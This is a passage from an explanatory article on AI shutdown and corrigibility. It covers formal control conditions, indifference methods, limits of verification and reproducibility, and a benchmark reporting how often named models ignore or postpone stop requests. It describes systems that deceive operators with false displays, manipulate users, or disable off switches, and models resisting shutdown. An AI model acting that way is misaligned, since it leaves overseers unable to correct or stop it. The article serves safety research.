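so the belt is not fully obedient. If the operators only ever press stop at normal load, it is obedient on distribution, but this depends on their habits. A new shift manager who sometimes stopped the line on busy days would end it without anyone touching the belt.

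A system that would ignore a request can do harm even if nobody makes that request, because the system may influence which requests people make. Suppose the belt's computer also runs the display that shows operators the load. Running the belt earns 1 on a normal day and costs 5 in damaged goods on a busy one (one day in ten), and a stopped belt earns nothing. Operators press stop, without a code, whenever the display shows high load. In one version the display is accurate, and in the other it always shows "normal".

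| Mode | Display | Requests in 1,000 days | Requests ignored | Average payoff per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Accurate | About 100 | All of them | 0.4 |
| Standard | Always "normal" | None | None | 0.4 |
| Strict | Accurate | About 100 | None | 0.9 |
| Strict | Always "normal" | None | None | 0.4 |

In standard mode, the false display reduces the number of ignored requests from about 100 to zero, but the damage to the goods is exactly the same. A system that keeps people from making the requests it would ignore will have a perfect record. This seems to be the best reason to define obedience by intervention.

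Strict mode with a false display is a harder case for the theory. The belt would stop whenever anyone pressed the button, so it is obedient. The operators see "normal" every day, and given that information, running the belt is worth 0.4 on average, which is better than stopping it. They are therefore vigilant even though they never press stop. The belt is also cautious, so it is shutdown instructable, even though the display keeps operators from stopping it on days when they would want to and leaves them 0.5 a day worse off. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious system that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by deceiving people or withholding information. That claim looks too strong, because their conditions guarantee only that people do at least as well as with the system off, and people might do much better if properly informed.

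If running the belt on a busy day were worth −20 instead of −5, running it every day would be worth −1.1 on average. Vigilant operators would then have to press stop every day. Operators who trusted the display wouldn't press it at all, and the belt would fail the vigilance condition.

None of this depends on whether the display is wrong because of a loose wire or because the computer gains something from the error. Soares and colleagues' ban on attempts to deceive would cover only the second case.

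A system can also influence people towards shutting it down. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains it, a system must shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and must not try to prevent or cause the pressing. The paper drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because it may be good for a system to encourage people to turn it off if its actions would lead to catastrophe. It also limits the requirements to specified circumstances, since different circumstances may call for different behaviour.

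Carey and Everitt's conditions also allow a system to cause its operators to request shutdown. This seems right for emergencies, but a system that frightened its operators into turning it off every morning would also meet all three conditions, and so count as under control, even though it would be useless.

### If people wanted something else

In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed another way to think about corrigibility. Turner argued that people want to be able to correct an AI system because they may not know exactly what they want, or may change their minds, so they need a system that doesn't get in their way across a wide range of aims. Turner called this non-obstruction. A system is non-obstructive for a set of aims if, for each aim in the set, people who had that aim and acted on it would do at least as well with the system on as with it off.

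Carey and Everitt express this in terms of their chain. They replace the rule that determines U to change the human's aims, and the rule that determines H to change the human's requests to match, while keeping the system's policy the same. A policy is non-obstructive if it "weakly outperforms shutdown" after every such change in a given set.

The preprint defines non-obstruction with a strict inequality, E[U] > E[U_{S=0}]. Carey's thesis has E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] instead, which must be the intended definition. If someone requests shutdown every time and the system always obeys, the result is exactly what shutdown would give, so the two sides are equal. With the strict inequality, this perfectly obedient system would be obstructive, and the paper's main theorem would be false.

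The theorem is that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human stays vigilant wherever they were vigilant before the change.

Obedience and vigilance together imply non-obstruction. Obedience still holds when the human's aims change, because the system's response to do(H = 0) doesn't depend on why the human would have made the request or how good they think the outcome is. We assume that vigilance also holds. The argument that E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] under the old aims therefore applies to the new ones too.

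**From non-obstruction to obedience and vigilance.** Suppose a policy isn't obedient, so the system might ignore a request in some situation. Now imagine people who make a request in that situation and lose a great deal if the system ignores it. If the loss is large enough, they would be better off with the system shut down, so the policy is obstructive. Likewise, a policy that doesn't ensure vigilance is obstructive for people who make the same requests as before but lose enough whenever the system continues and they should have stopped it.

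For example, in standard mode with an accurate display, the belt averages 0.4 a day if running on a busy day loses 5, which is better than leaving it off. If the operators switch to more fragile goods and running on a busy day loses 20, they still press stop on busy days and the belt still ignores them. The average then falls to −1.1, so the belt obstructs these operators. In strict mode it would average 0.9 however fragile the goods were.

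The theorem's restriction to changes that preserve vigilance is significant. In strict mode with the false display, the move to fragile goods also makes operators worse off than having the belt off would. But this doesn't violate the theorem's conditions, because operators who trust the display are no longer vigilant after the change. So the belt can meet those conditions and still make operators worse off when their aims change, if it has left them without the information their new aims require.

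Whether a system counts as obstructive also depends on which options are compared. Carey and Everitt compare letting the system continue with shutting it down, once it has made its first decision. The computer that took over the cold store passes this test, since continuing costs 10 and shutdown costs 50. Carey and Everitt accept that, for this reason, non-obstruction does not require caution. Turner compares turning the system on with leaving it off. By that standard the computer is obstructive, because its owners would have been better off never turning it on. Turner's comparison seems more useful for someone deciding whether to install a system.

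### Doing the right thing without being asked

A system might not need shutdown requests if it knew when to shut down. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if the system shuts down whenever continuing is expected to be worse, given what the human can see. Like a vigilant human, it may be overly careful and choose shutdown more often than necessary. A policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious also guarantees that the human does at least as well as the neutral level. Shutdown alignment also has the practical advantage that nobody has to watch the system all the time.

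Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the reverse is not true. The chatbot that manipulates and inverts is shutdown aligned, because it always stops when the user would want it to. Suppose the user's aims change, and they now only want the chatbot to do what they ask, which is worth 1 to them, while being disobeyed is worth −1. The chatbot always does the opposite of what they ask, so they get −1 every time. If it were shut down regardless, they would get what they asked for half the time, for an average of 0. By these figures, which Carey and Everitt report, the chatbot is obstructive because it leaves the user worse off than shutdown would.

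That example depends on people who value obedience for its own sake, which may seem contrived. A more ordinary example is a belt with no working button that reads the load and stops itself on busy days. It averages 0.9 a day, the same as the strict belt with an accurate display. Then the owners start shipping a product that breaks at normal load, which loses 5 on each normal day. The operators press the button, but the belt keeps running at normal load as it did before. They lose 4.5 a day on average and would be better off with the belt unplugged.

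A designer could respond by giving the system a better model of what people want, so that it adapts to the new product. This helps with every change the designer foresaw. Carey and Everitt allow that a shutdown aligned system might be non-obstructive for some limited set of changes, but point out that a shutdown instructable system would then be non-obstructive for that set too. They also prove that a cautious, shutdown aligned system must ensure vigilance and obey the requests people actually make if it doesn't always shut down, its decision settles whether it shuts down, and it remains uncertain about what the human values. This result doesn't apply to the manipulative chatbot, because it can work out exactly what each user wants.

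### Measuring how much people's aims matter

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making corrigibility an AI system's only goal. The paper describes a corrigible system as one that empowers its principal, the person it works for, to understand, guide, modify and control it. This goes beyond non-obstruction, which requires only that the system doesn't leave people worse off.

Max Harms, who developed this proposal, also tried to measure empowerment with a formula. Roughly, the formula asks how much better things would go by someone's values if their actions expressed those values and not some others. Let v and v′ be two sets of values drawn at random from the same distribution. Let f(v′, v) be the outcome when a person's real values are v′ but their action expresses v. Then:

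power = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v′, v′))]

Both terms score the outcome by v. In the first, the action expresses v, and in the second, it expresses v′.

Suppose a belt can run, stop or catch fire. Half of operators want it to run and half want it to stop. An operator's score is 1 if the belt does what they want, 0 if it does the opposite and −10 if it catches fire. With an obedient belt, the two terms differ only when v and v′ differ. This happens half the time, and the difference is then 1 − 0 = 1, so the operator's power is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

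Harms later abandoned the formula after realising that a system could score highly by doing terrible things. For example, a belt could read its operators' minds, obey any request that doesn't match what they really want, and catch fire whenever a request does match. When v and v′ differ, the first term is 1 and the second is −10, a difference of 11. When they are the same, both terms are −10, so the difference is 0. The operator's power is therefore 5.5, eleven times as much as with the obedient belt. But real operators generally ask for what they want, so this belt would nearly always catch fire.

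The problem is that the second term is subtracted, so a system can raise its score by making that term worse. Non-obstruction compares each outcome with what people would get if the system were off. In Turner's version, the system can't improve its result by making the off outcome worse. The burning belt fails this test immediately. But non-obstruction gives only a yes or no for each aim, so it can't rank two systems that both pass.

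### Building systems that accept shutdown

Researchers have tried several ways to make a system meet these conditions, and most do better on obedience than on vigilance.

One approach is to make the system indifferent to whether anyone asks it to shut down. Under utility indifference, the system gets extra reward after a shutdown request, set so that it expects to lose nothing by the request. It then has no reason to prevent one. But it also has no reason to prepare for one, and may create other agents that won't shut down. Causal indifference corrects this by choosing the policy that maximises

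E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N is the reward for the system's ordinary task and R_S penalises it for failing to shut down. Because the formula sets H by intervention, the system gains nothing by influencing the real request, but it does gain by being ready to obey. Carey and Everitt find that this still gives it no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a related method that works with any goal. The method rewards each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected any updates. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports that, in tests on navigation puzzles and on language models writing code, systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when there were no updates. Of Carey and Everitt's three conditions, the method itself covers only obedience,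 so vigilance and caution depend on the original goal.

Nayebi gives the system five separate objectives: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. They have weights α₁ to α₅, in that order, with large enough gaps that the task can never override the others. If the task is worth between −B and B, one requirement is

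α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

The system always waits for the human's decision instead of acting at once. Waiting adds 2α₁ to its score, which is more than the most it could lose on truthfulness, side effects and the task combined (2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅).

Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution in proving that people benefit from this, whereas Carey and Everitt require the system's policy to ensure vigilance. The truthfulness objective helps, but it requires only that every message be true, so a system can satisfy it by sending no messages, as a display that went blank on busy days would.

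Another approach is to make the system uncertain about its own goal. In the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system is meant to do what a human wants but is uncertain what that is, so it treats the human's decision to switch it off as useful information. Suppose the belt's computer has the same goal as its operators, but only the operators can see the load. Running without asking is worth 0.4 a day and letting the operators decide is worth 0.9, so the computer has a reason to keep the stop button working.

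This reason disappears if the computer gets its own load sensor, because it can then earn 0.9 without the operators. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raised this problem, since a system with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* also conjectures that real systems mostly act as if their goals were settled, in which case they never have the uncertainty that would make them defer. Carey and Everitt add that such a system may ignore people who give imperfect instructions, or be overconfident in a mistaken view of what they value.

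Carey and Everitt's own method is to maximise whatever reward the designer likes, but only among policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy satisfies all three, the method will find one. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of U, the human's true utility. Anyone who could write down U could build a system that simply maximised it, and would have much less need to ask it to shut down. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, though they don't show that any would be good enough. For example, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could make shutdown safer.

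Approximations also conflict with the conditions because these require obedience and vigilance with probability 1. The theorem needs this because it allows for people with any aims, including people for whom a single ignored request would be a disaster. If the possible loss is limited, a lower probability can be enough. For example, if a system ignores one request in a thousand and the resulting loss is never more than 50, the average loss per request is at most 0.05. Nayebi proves a result of this kind, in which the probability of a failure is at most proportional to the errors in the system's learned objectives and its planning. Such a guarantee is probably enough for a conveyor belt, but it is less reassuring for a system that could do unlimited harm in a single failure.

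Obedience requires a definition of shutdown, though it doesn't refer to anyone's values. Shutdown is easy to define for the belt, because its motor is either turning or not. Carey and Everitt point out that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off one that has handed its work to other agents might achieve nothing. They suggest that a system that shuts down should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. These two aims can conflict. For example, a system that manages a power grid may need an hour to hand it over safely, and it has to keep influencing the grid during that hour.

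## Finding out what the system would do

Whether a system is obedient depends partly on how it would respond to requests that nobody has made, which a log of past requests can't show. If the system is deterministic, each such question has one definite answer. Operators can prove what the system must do, run a copy of it, or infer the answer from cases already tried.

A proof can cover a huge set of inputs at once, but it needs an exact description of both the system and the set. Running a copy of the system shows exactly what it would output for one input at a time, provided everything else that affects the output is the same. Trials usually take the fewest resources, but they give only a failure rate, and only for inputs like those tested.

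All three are possible for the conveyor belt. Its rule is stop = press AND (strict OR normal load OR code 7391). In strict mode the part in brackets is always true, so stop = press. This proves that the button works in strict mode for all 20,002 combinations of load and code. An engineer who didn't know the rule could connect a spare controller to a dummy motor and try all 80,008 combinations of inputs and settings, which would take about 67 hours at three seconds each. An operator with only the log knows that the button worked 40 times out of 40.

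### Programs that no procedure can decide

No method of proof works for every program. The classic result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine, from a program and its input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no procedure gets this right in every case. The usual proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure halts(P, x) that always finishes and correctly answers whether program P finishes on input x.
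2. Write a program D that takes the text of a program P and runs halts(P, P). If the answer is "yes", D loops forever. If the answer is "no", D finishes.
3. Now run D on its own text. If halts(D, D) gives "yes", D loops forever, and if it gives "no", D finishes. The answer is wrong either way.
4. So there is no such procedure.

Henry Rice extended the result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. One such property is accepting exactly one input, as a password checker does. The belt has a similar property in standard mode at high load, when exactly one code works. Anyone can see this from the belt's rule, but no procedure could determine it for every program that somebody might load into the controller.

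In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied these results to AI far more intelligent than any human. They call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could always decide whether program R harms people when it runs on input D. For any program T and input I, we can write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T finishes on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and would have at least one harmful action available, and conclude that no algorithm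 can solve the containment problem.

The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no procedure can correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless. Operators have one particular program, and they can refuse to run it if they can't tell whether it is harmful. Suppose a checker answers "safe", "harmful" or "don't know" and blocks every program it hasn't found safe. If its "safe" answers are always correct, no harmful program gets through. It will also block some harmless programs, so it doesn't meet the definition of containment that Alfonseca and colleagues use, which requires that harmless programs run. That is often an acceptable tradeoff, although a checker that blocked everything would be useless.

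Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate how hard such problems are, but the example also shows that particular cases can be solvable. Among simple machines that have the same number of states and eventually finish, a busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols. No procedure can identify busy beavers in general. In 2016 nobody knew which five-state machine was the busy beaver, and the best candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that this candidate is the busy beaver. Proof can also establish that a machine finishes when running a copy can't. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a six-state machine that finishes after more than 10^36,534 steps, far too many for any computer to carry out one by one.

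Real computers also have finite memory, and a machine with n bits of it has at most 2ⁿ states. If the machine is deterministic, receives no further input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle forever. So after 2ⁿ steps it has either finished or never will. This makes the halting problem decidable for real machines, but only in principle, since even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10^90 states.

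*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) contains a similar pair of results for transformer encoders, which are close relatives of language models. No algorithm can determine, for every encoder, whether some input makes it give a certain answer. An algorithm can do this for a class of encoders that compute with fixed-width numbers, as real hardware does, but the worst cases take exponentially long.

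Time limits also make it easier to find out what a system would do. Anyone with an exact copy of an agent can learn whether it will delete a file within ten minutes by running the copy for ten minutes, even if the agent writes and runs programs of its own.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that people can verify restricted programs. They answer that this works only when both the programs and their inputs are highly restricted, as in train scheduling, while a superintelligent machine would run programs in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. Their point about the language seems weak, because the belt's rule would be no harder to check if someone rewrote it in Python. Their point about the world is much stronger, because to prove that a system harms nobody, someone would first have to describe both harm and the relevant parts of the world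 mathematically. That difficulty doesn't depend on Turing's proof about halting, though.

### What verification costs

A neural network is a finite formula, so engineers can try to prove things about it. They give a verification tool the network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The tool proves that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, finds an input for which it doesn't, or runs out of time.

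Take a network with two ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

We want to prove that y is never more than 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two limits shows only that y ≤ 2. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit gives 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. This completes the proof, but each further unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so with 300 units there could be 2^300. The best tools calculate tighter limits from the start so they have to split less often.

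Probably no method can verify every neural network quickly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that encode logic puzzles called 3-SAT as networks. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. A puzzle with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden units, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input produces a certain output. A tool that could verify all such networks quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

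The competition's other problems give a fair idea of what people now try to verify:

| Network | Size | What the tools try to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
| Sentence classifiers | 128 hidden units | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers, 3 attention heads | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the class |
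| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | Changing some or all of the 150,528 pixel values slightly doesn't change the class |

Researchers have made considerable progress on the aircraft networks. The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. The VGG-16 network is large, but its problems cover only small changes to particular images, not every input the network might receive. The vision transformers are tiny and classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly.

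Longer time limits don't remove the problem. One participant took six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, and gave a leading tool up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of them, and on 14.33% of the problems for the worst network. Such training also lowers accuracy. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% of test images correctly, and the tool could prove that its answer would stay the same under such changes for only 35.5% of test images.

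The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying it. An early prototype made 955 such errors, and the winner made one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while the network itself uses rounded numbers, so a proof can be wrong about inputs extremely close to a boundary. A careful operator would want to know whether a proof covered exact or rounded arithmetic.

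Language models are even harder to verify because, according to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), approximation errors build up across their attention layers until the limits are too loose to be informative. That paper therefore proves properties only of the last part of guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that exact solvers and related methods so far apply only to small networks, though it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

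Even then, somebody would have to define the set of inputs. "Every image in which no pixel value changes by more than 1/255" is precise, but nobody has an equally precise description of "every request to stop". The competition's sentence classifiers instead rely on rewordings of a sentence, generated by a language model and other methods. Another model turns each rewording into 30 numbers, and the tool checks the smallest box that contains all the results. The proof covers everything in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it, and the proof doesn't cover the model that produced the numbers.

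### A forecast that the system can read

A prediction can also fail because the system receives it as input. Suppose an engineer posts a forecast on a screen, and the belt's computer is programmed to read the forecast and do the opposite.

| Posted forecast | What the belt does |
| --- | --- |
| "It will run" | Stops |
| "It will stop" | Runs |

Neither posted forecast can be right, even though the program is deterministic and only one line long. The engineer can still predict the belt perfectly in private: after posting "it will run", they can write "it will stop" on a piece of paper and be right every time. The posted forecast fails because it is one of the belt's inputs. If f(q) is what the belt does after reading forecast q, the forecast is right only if f(q) = q, and no q satisfies this here. The program D in the halting proof likewise looks up the answer about itself and does the opposite.

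Most things that react to forecasts don't make every forecast wrong. Suppose a café announces how many customers it expects, and because people dislike crowds, the number who come is 90 minus half the number announced. If the café announces 80, only 50 people come. If it announces 60, then 60 come and the announcement is correct.

Operators who write "you always comply with requests to stop" in a system prompt change the model's input. They then have to predict what the model will do with that sentence in its prompt, which may differ from what it would have done without it.

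### Running a copy

A copy gives the right answer without any insight into how the system works. If y = f(x, s), then any machine that computes the same f from the same x and s will produce y. The hard part is making sure that they really are the same. For an agent built on a language model, the list includes:

| What to hold fixed | How a copy can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | The provider has updated the model |
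| Full context | A line is missing from the system prompt, the conversation or a document |
| Seed | The seed is the same, but the program has already used a different number of random draws |
| Tool results | A database, a webpage or the clock has changed |
| Software | A new version does the arithmetic in a different order |
| Hardware | A different type or number of chips rounds differently |
| Batching | Other people's requests are running at the same time |

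Operators who use a model over the internet often can't control the weights, software, hardware or batching. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, therefore treats rerunning the same prompt a month later as a new experiment. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both the settings requested and those actually sent to the provider.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but rounding can still change the tokens' scores when the computer adds numbers in a different order. If the computer keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

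The order in which a chip adds numbers changes when the batch size does. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip that has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. For one request, the chip splits the work between two cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). For four requests, each core handles whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right. Many engineers instead blamed parallel hardware, on the theory that numbers are added in whatever order the parts of the chip finish. Thinking Machines showed that this isn't the usual cause. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time.

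Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Presumably the two continuations had such close scores that rounding differences changed which one scored higher.

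The remedy is to make the arithmetic batch-invariant, so that a request gets the same result whatever the size or contents of its batch. Thinking Machines did this by fixing the order of addition in the three operations where it could vary. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

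### Faster ways to get the same answer twice

LMSYS adopted the method for its SGLang software the same month, and much of the work since has focused on making it faster. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if just one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, and total output fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second. It proposes instead generating text the fast way, checking it against the repeatable result, and going back whenever the two differ.

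Zhao and colleagues noticed that, for most ordinary operations, a request's result doesn't depend on its position in the batch as long as the batch's size stays the same. This property is weaker than batch invariance but nearly as useful. Their system, CoRun, therefore processes each prompt by itself and then generates the replies in batches of a fixed size, filling empty places with dummy requests. It also attaches the random numbers to the request, so moving a request to another place doesn't change its draws. In one test with 32 requests, a single generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary arithmetic, 88.4 with batch-invariant arithmetic and 32.6 with CoRun.

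*BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size of the batch, but protects only selected requests. But developers may not have to give up batch invariance to get good speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant and deterministic arithmetic throughout training and use, with minimal loss of speed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the much larger slowdowns that Zhao and colleagues measured, because DeepSeek wrote its own versions of the operations for its own model.

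All these methods are for text, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no evaluated equivalent for image generators. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee also holds only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work between chips stay the same, so a copy on a different type of chip may still give a different answer.

### How one early change spreads

Each token a language model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single change can affect everything that follows. If rounding changed one token in 10,000 at random, about 10% of 1,000-token replies would contain a change. In an agent's run of 50,000 tokens, the chance of at least one change would be over 99%.

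In an agent, the change also spreads through the outside world. Let xₜ be everything the agent has in front of it at step t, yₜ its action and rₜ the result that comes back. Then:

- yₜ = f(xₜ)
- xₜ₊₁ = xₜ followed by yₜ and rₜ

Suppose a company asks an agent to buy 500 boxes, and two runs differ in one word of the first search:

| Step | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First action | Searches for "cardboard boxes" | Searches for "carton boxes" |
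| Result | Price list from a supplier in Leeds | Price list from a supplier in Hull |
| Second action | Asks the Leeds supplier for 500 | Asks the Hull supplier for 500 |
| Result | "In stock" | "Only 300 left" |
| Third action | Orders 500 boxes | Reports that it couldn't fill the order |

The function f is the same in both runs, but the inputs differ at every step after the first action. Someone who used the first run to predict the second would get every later step wrong.

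Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found that even replaying an agent's recorded actions can be difficult. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents, without calling the language model. When they restored the seed and other declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

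The size of that gap depends on what counts as a match. Twenty-five of the runs that failed with the declared settings differed in printed text about when login tokens would expire, and 24 of those still ended with the same database changes and test results. If we ignore printed text, the comparison is 66 runs against 70. Ignoring it may be good enough for a person who only wants to know how a recorded run ends, but a live agent reads the printed text and might act on it.

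Two copies can also pass every check and then behave differently. Liu and Lu had two replays with the same printed output, database contents and test results, but different hidden positions in the sequence of random numbers. When sent the same request to reset a password, both gave the same reply but stored different data. Login tokens caused a more serious difference. One replay had created 20 different tokens, while the other had produced the same token each time because its random number generator was reset. Logging out with the latest token left the first token valid in the first replay but cancelled it in the second. A request to add a playlist using the first token then succeeded in the first replay and failed in the second.

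A replay doesn't show what would have happened if an operator had asked the agent to stop at step 5. To find out, someone has to restore the run up to step 5, insert the request and let the agent continue. If the agent keeps working, it may make tool calls that it didn't make in the original run, and the recording won't contain results for them. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore calls for either an explicit rule for handling these calls or a simulated environment that can respond to them.

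In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) offer a partial solution for testing changes to an agent's code. Their software reuses some recorded results and runs the other parts live with the new code. On six recorded failures, with simulated model replies, the tests failed for faulty code and passed for corrected code every time. This works well when a change affects only a few known points, but a request to stop may change everything after it.

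### What trials can show

Operators who can't get a proof or an exact copy have to generalise from cases. Let p be the probability that the system fails on an input drawn at random from some source. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a run of n successes would be surprising. To get a 95% upper bound, we find the value of p at which the chance of such a run is exactly 5%:

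(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For a large n this is close to 3/n. (GenCtrl's sample sizes come from the same expression.) The "95%" means that if we repeated the whole experiment many times, the true rate would be above the bound in at most 5% of the experiments.

The belt's log has 40 stops in 40 attempts, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7.2%. Yet in standard mode, under do(press) on a randomly chosen day without a code, the belt fails to stop 10% of the time. The bound is too low because operators pressed stop only at normal load, where the button always works, so they were certain to see no failures. If they had pressed it on 40 random days, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

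More trials of the same kind would move the bound further from the true rate. After 4,000 successful stops at normal load, the bound would be 0.07%, while the true rate under intervention would still be 10%. The belt is deterministic, and all 40 attempts used the same combination of standard mode, normal load, stop pressed and no code, so the operators had tested only one case of the belt's rule.

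An operator who knows that the load is high on 10% of days can get a valid bound from the same log. On the 90% of days with normal load, the failure rate is at most 7.2%. The log has no attempts at high load, so the failure rate on those days could be as high as 100%. The overall bound is 0.9 × 7.2% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 16.5%, and the true rate falls within it.

Operators could also run their trials on randomly chosen days. With 29 such days, they would have a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they already suspect that load matters, a single press on a busy day is enough, because in a deterministic system one failure shows that the same combination will always fail.

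### A test of stop instructions

*ShutdownMod* tests language models by inserting stop requests into recorded work, so the tests don't depend on when users happen to make such requests. The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of two collections of software problems, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on 50 recorded conversations between developers and coding agents (SWE-chat). They inserted six requests, such as a direct instruction to stop and a notice that someone had cancelled the task, at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. For the two collections of problems, the temperature was 1.0, and the researchers recorded the models' replies without executing any commands.

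The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the authorised operator. A reply counted as non-compliant if the model postponed stopping, refused or continued with the task. In another version, the models had no way to check, and the researchers used one position for each task and request, giving 300 trials for each model and collection. The table shows the percentage of non-compliant replies:

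| Model | SWE-bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, with check | SWE-chat, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
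| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 3.7 | 23.0 |

The researchers also hid stop requests in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, without a signature check. Stopping counted as a failure in these trials. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 trials, Grok in 15, Fable in one and Qwen in none.

A system that can recognise a test may behave differently in it.

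Each of the four models with a zero for SWE-chat complied in all 3,000 trials, which would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of requests it would ignore if the trials were independent. But the trials came from only 50 conversations, with 60 requests in each, and a model that complies once in a conversation may be likely to do so again. If we count each conversation as a single trial, the upper bound is 5.8%, and it applies to the share of similar conversations in which the model would ignore at least one of the 60 requests.

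## What oversight requires beyond these definitions

Even if a system obeys every request to stop, somebody has to make the request at the right moment. An overseer has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act in time, and needs the authority and means to act. Each formal definition of control covers at most part of this work, and a system can meet any one of them while oversight fails.

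### From noticing to acting

Suppose a fully obedient purchasing agent places 4,000 orders a day and shuts down whenever anyone tells it to. One afternoon it starts ordering everything twice. Each order looks normal on its own, so the company finds out only when the invoices arrive three weeks later. Obedience guarantees that the agent will shut down when told to, but during those three weeks nobody knew there was a reason to tell it.

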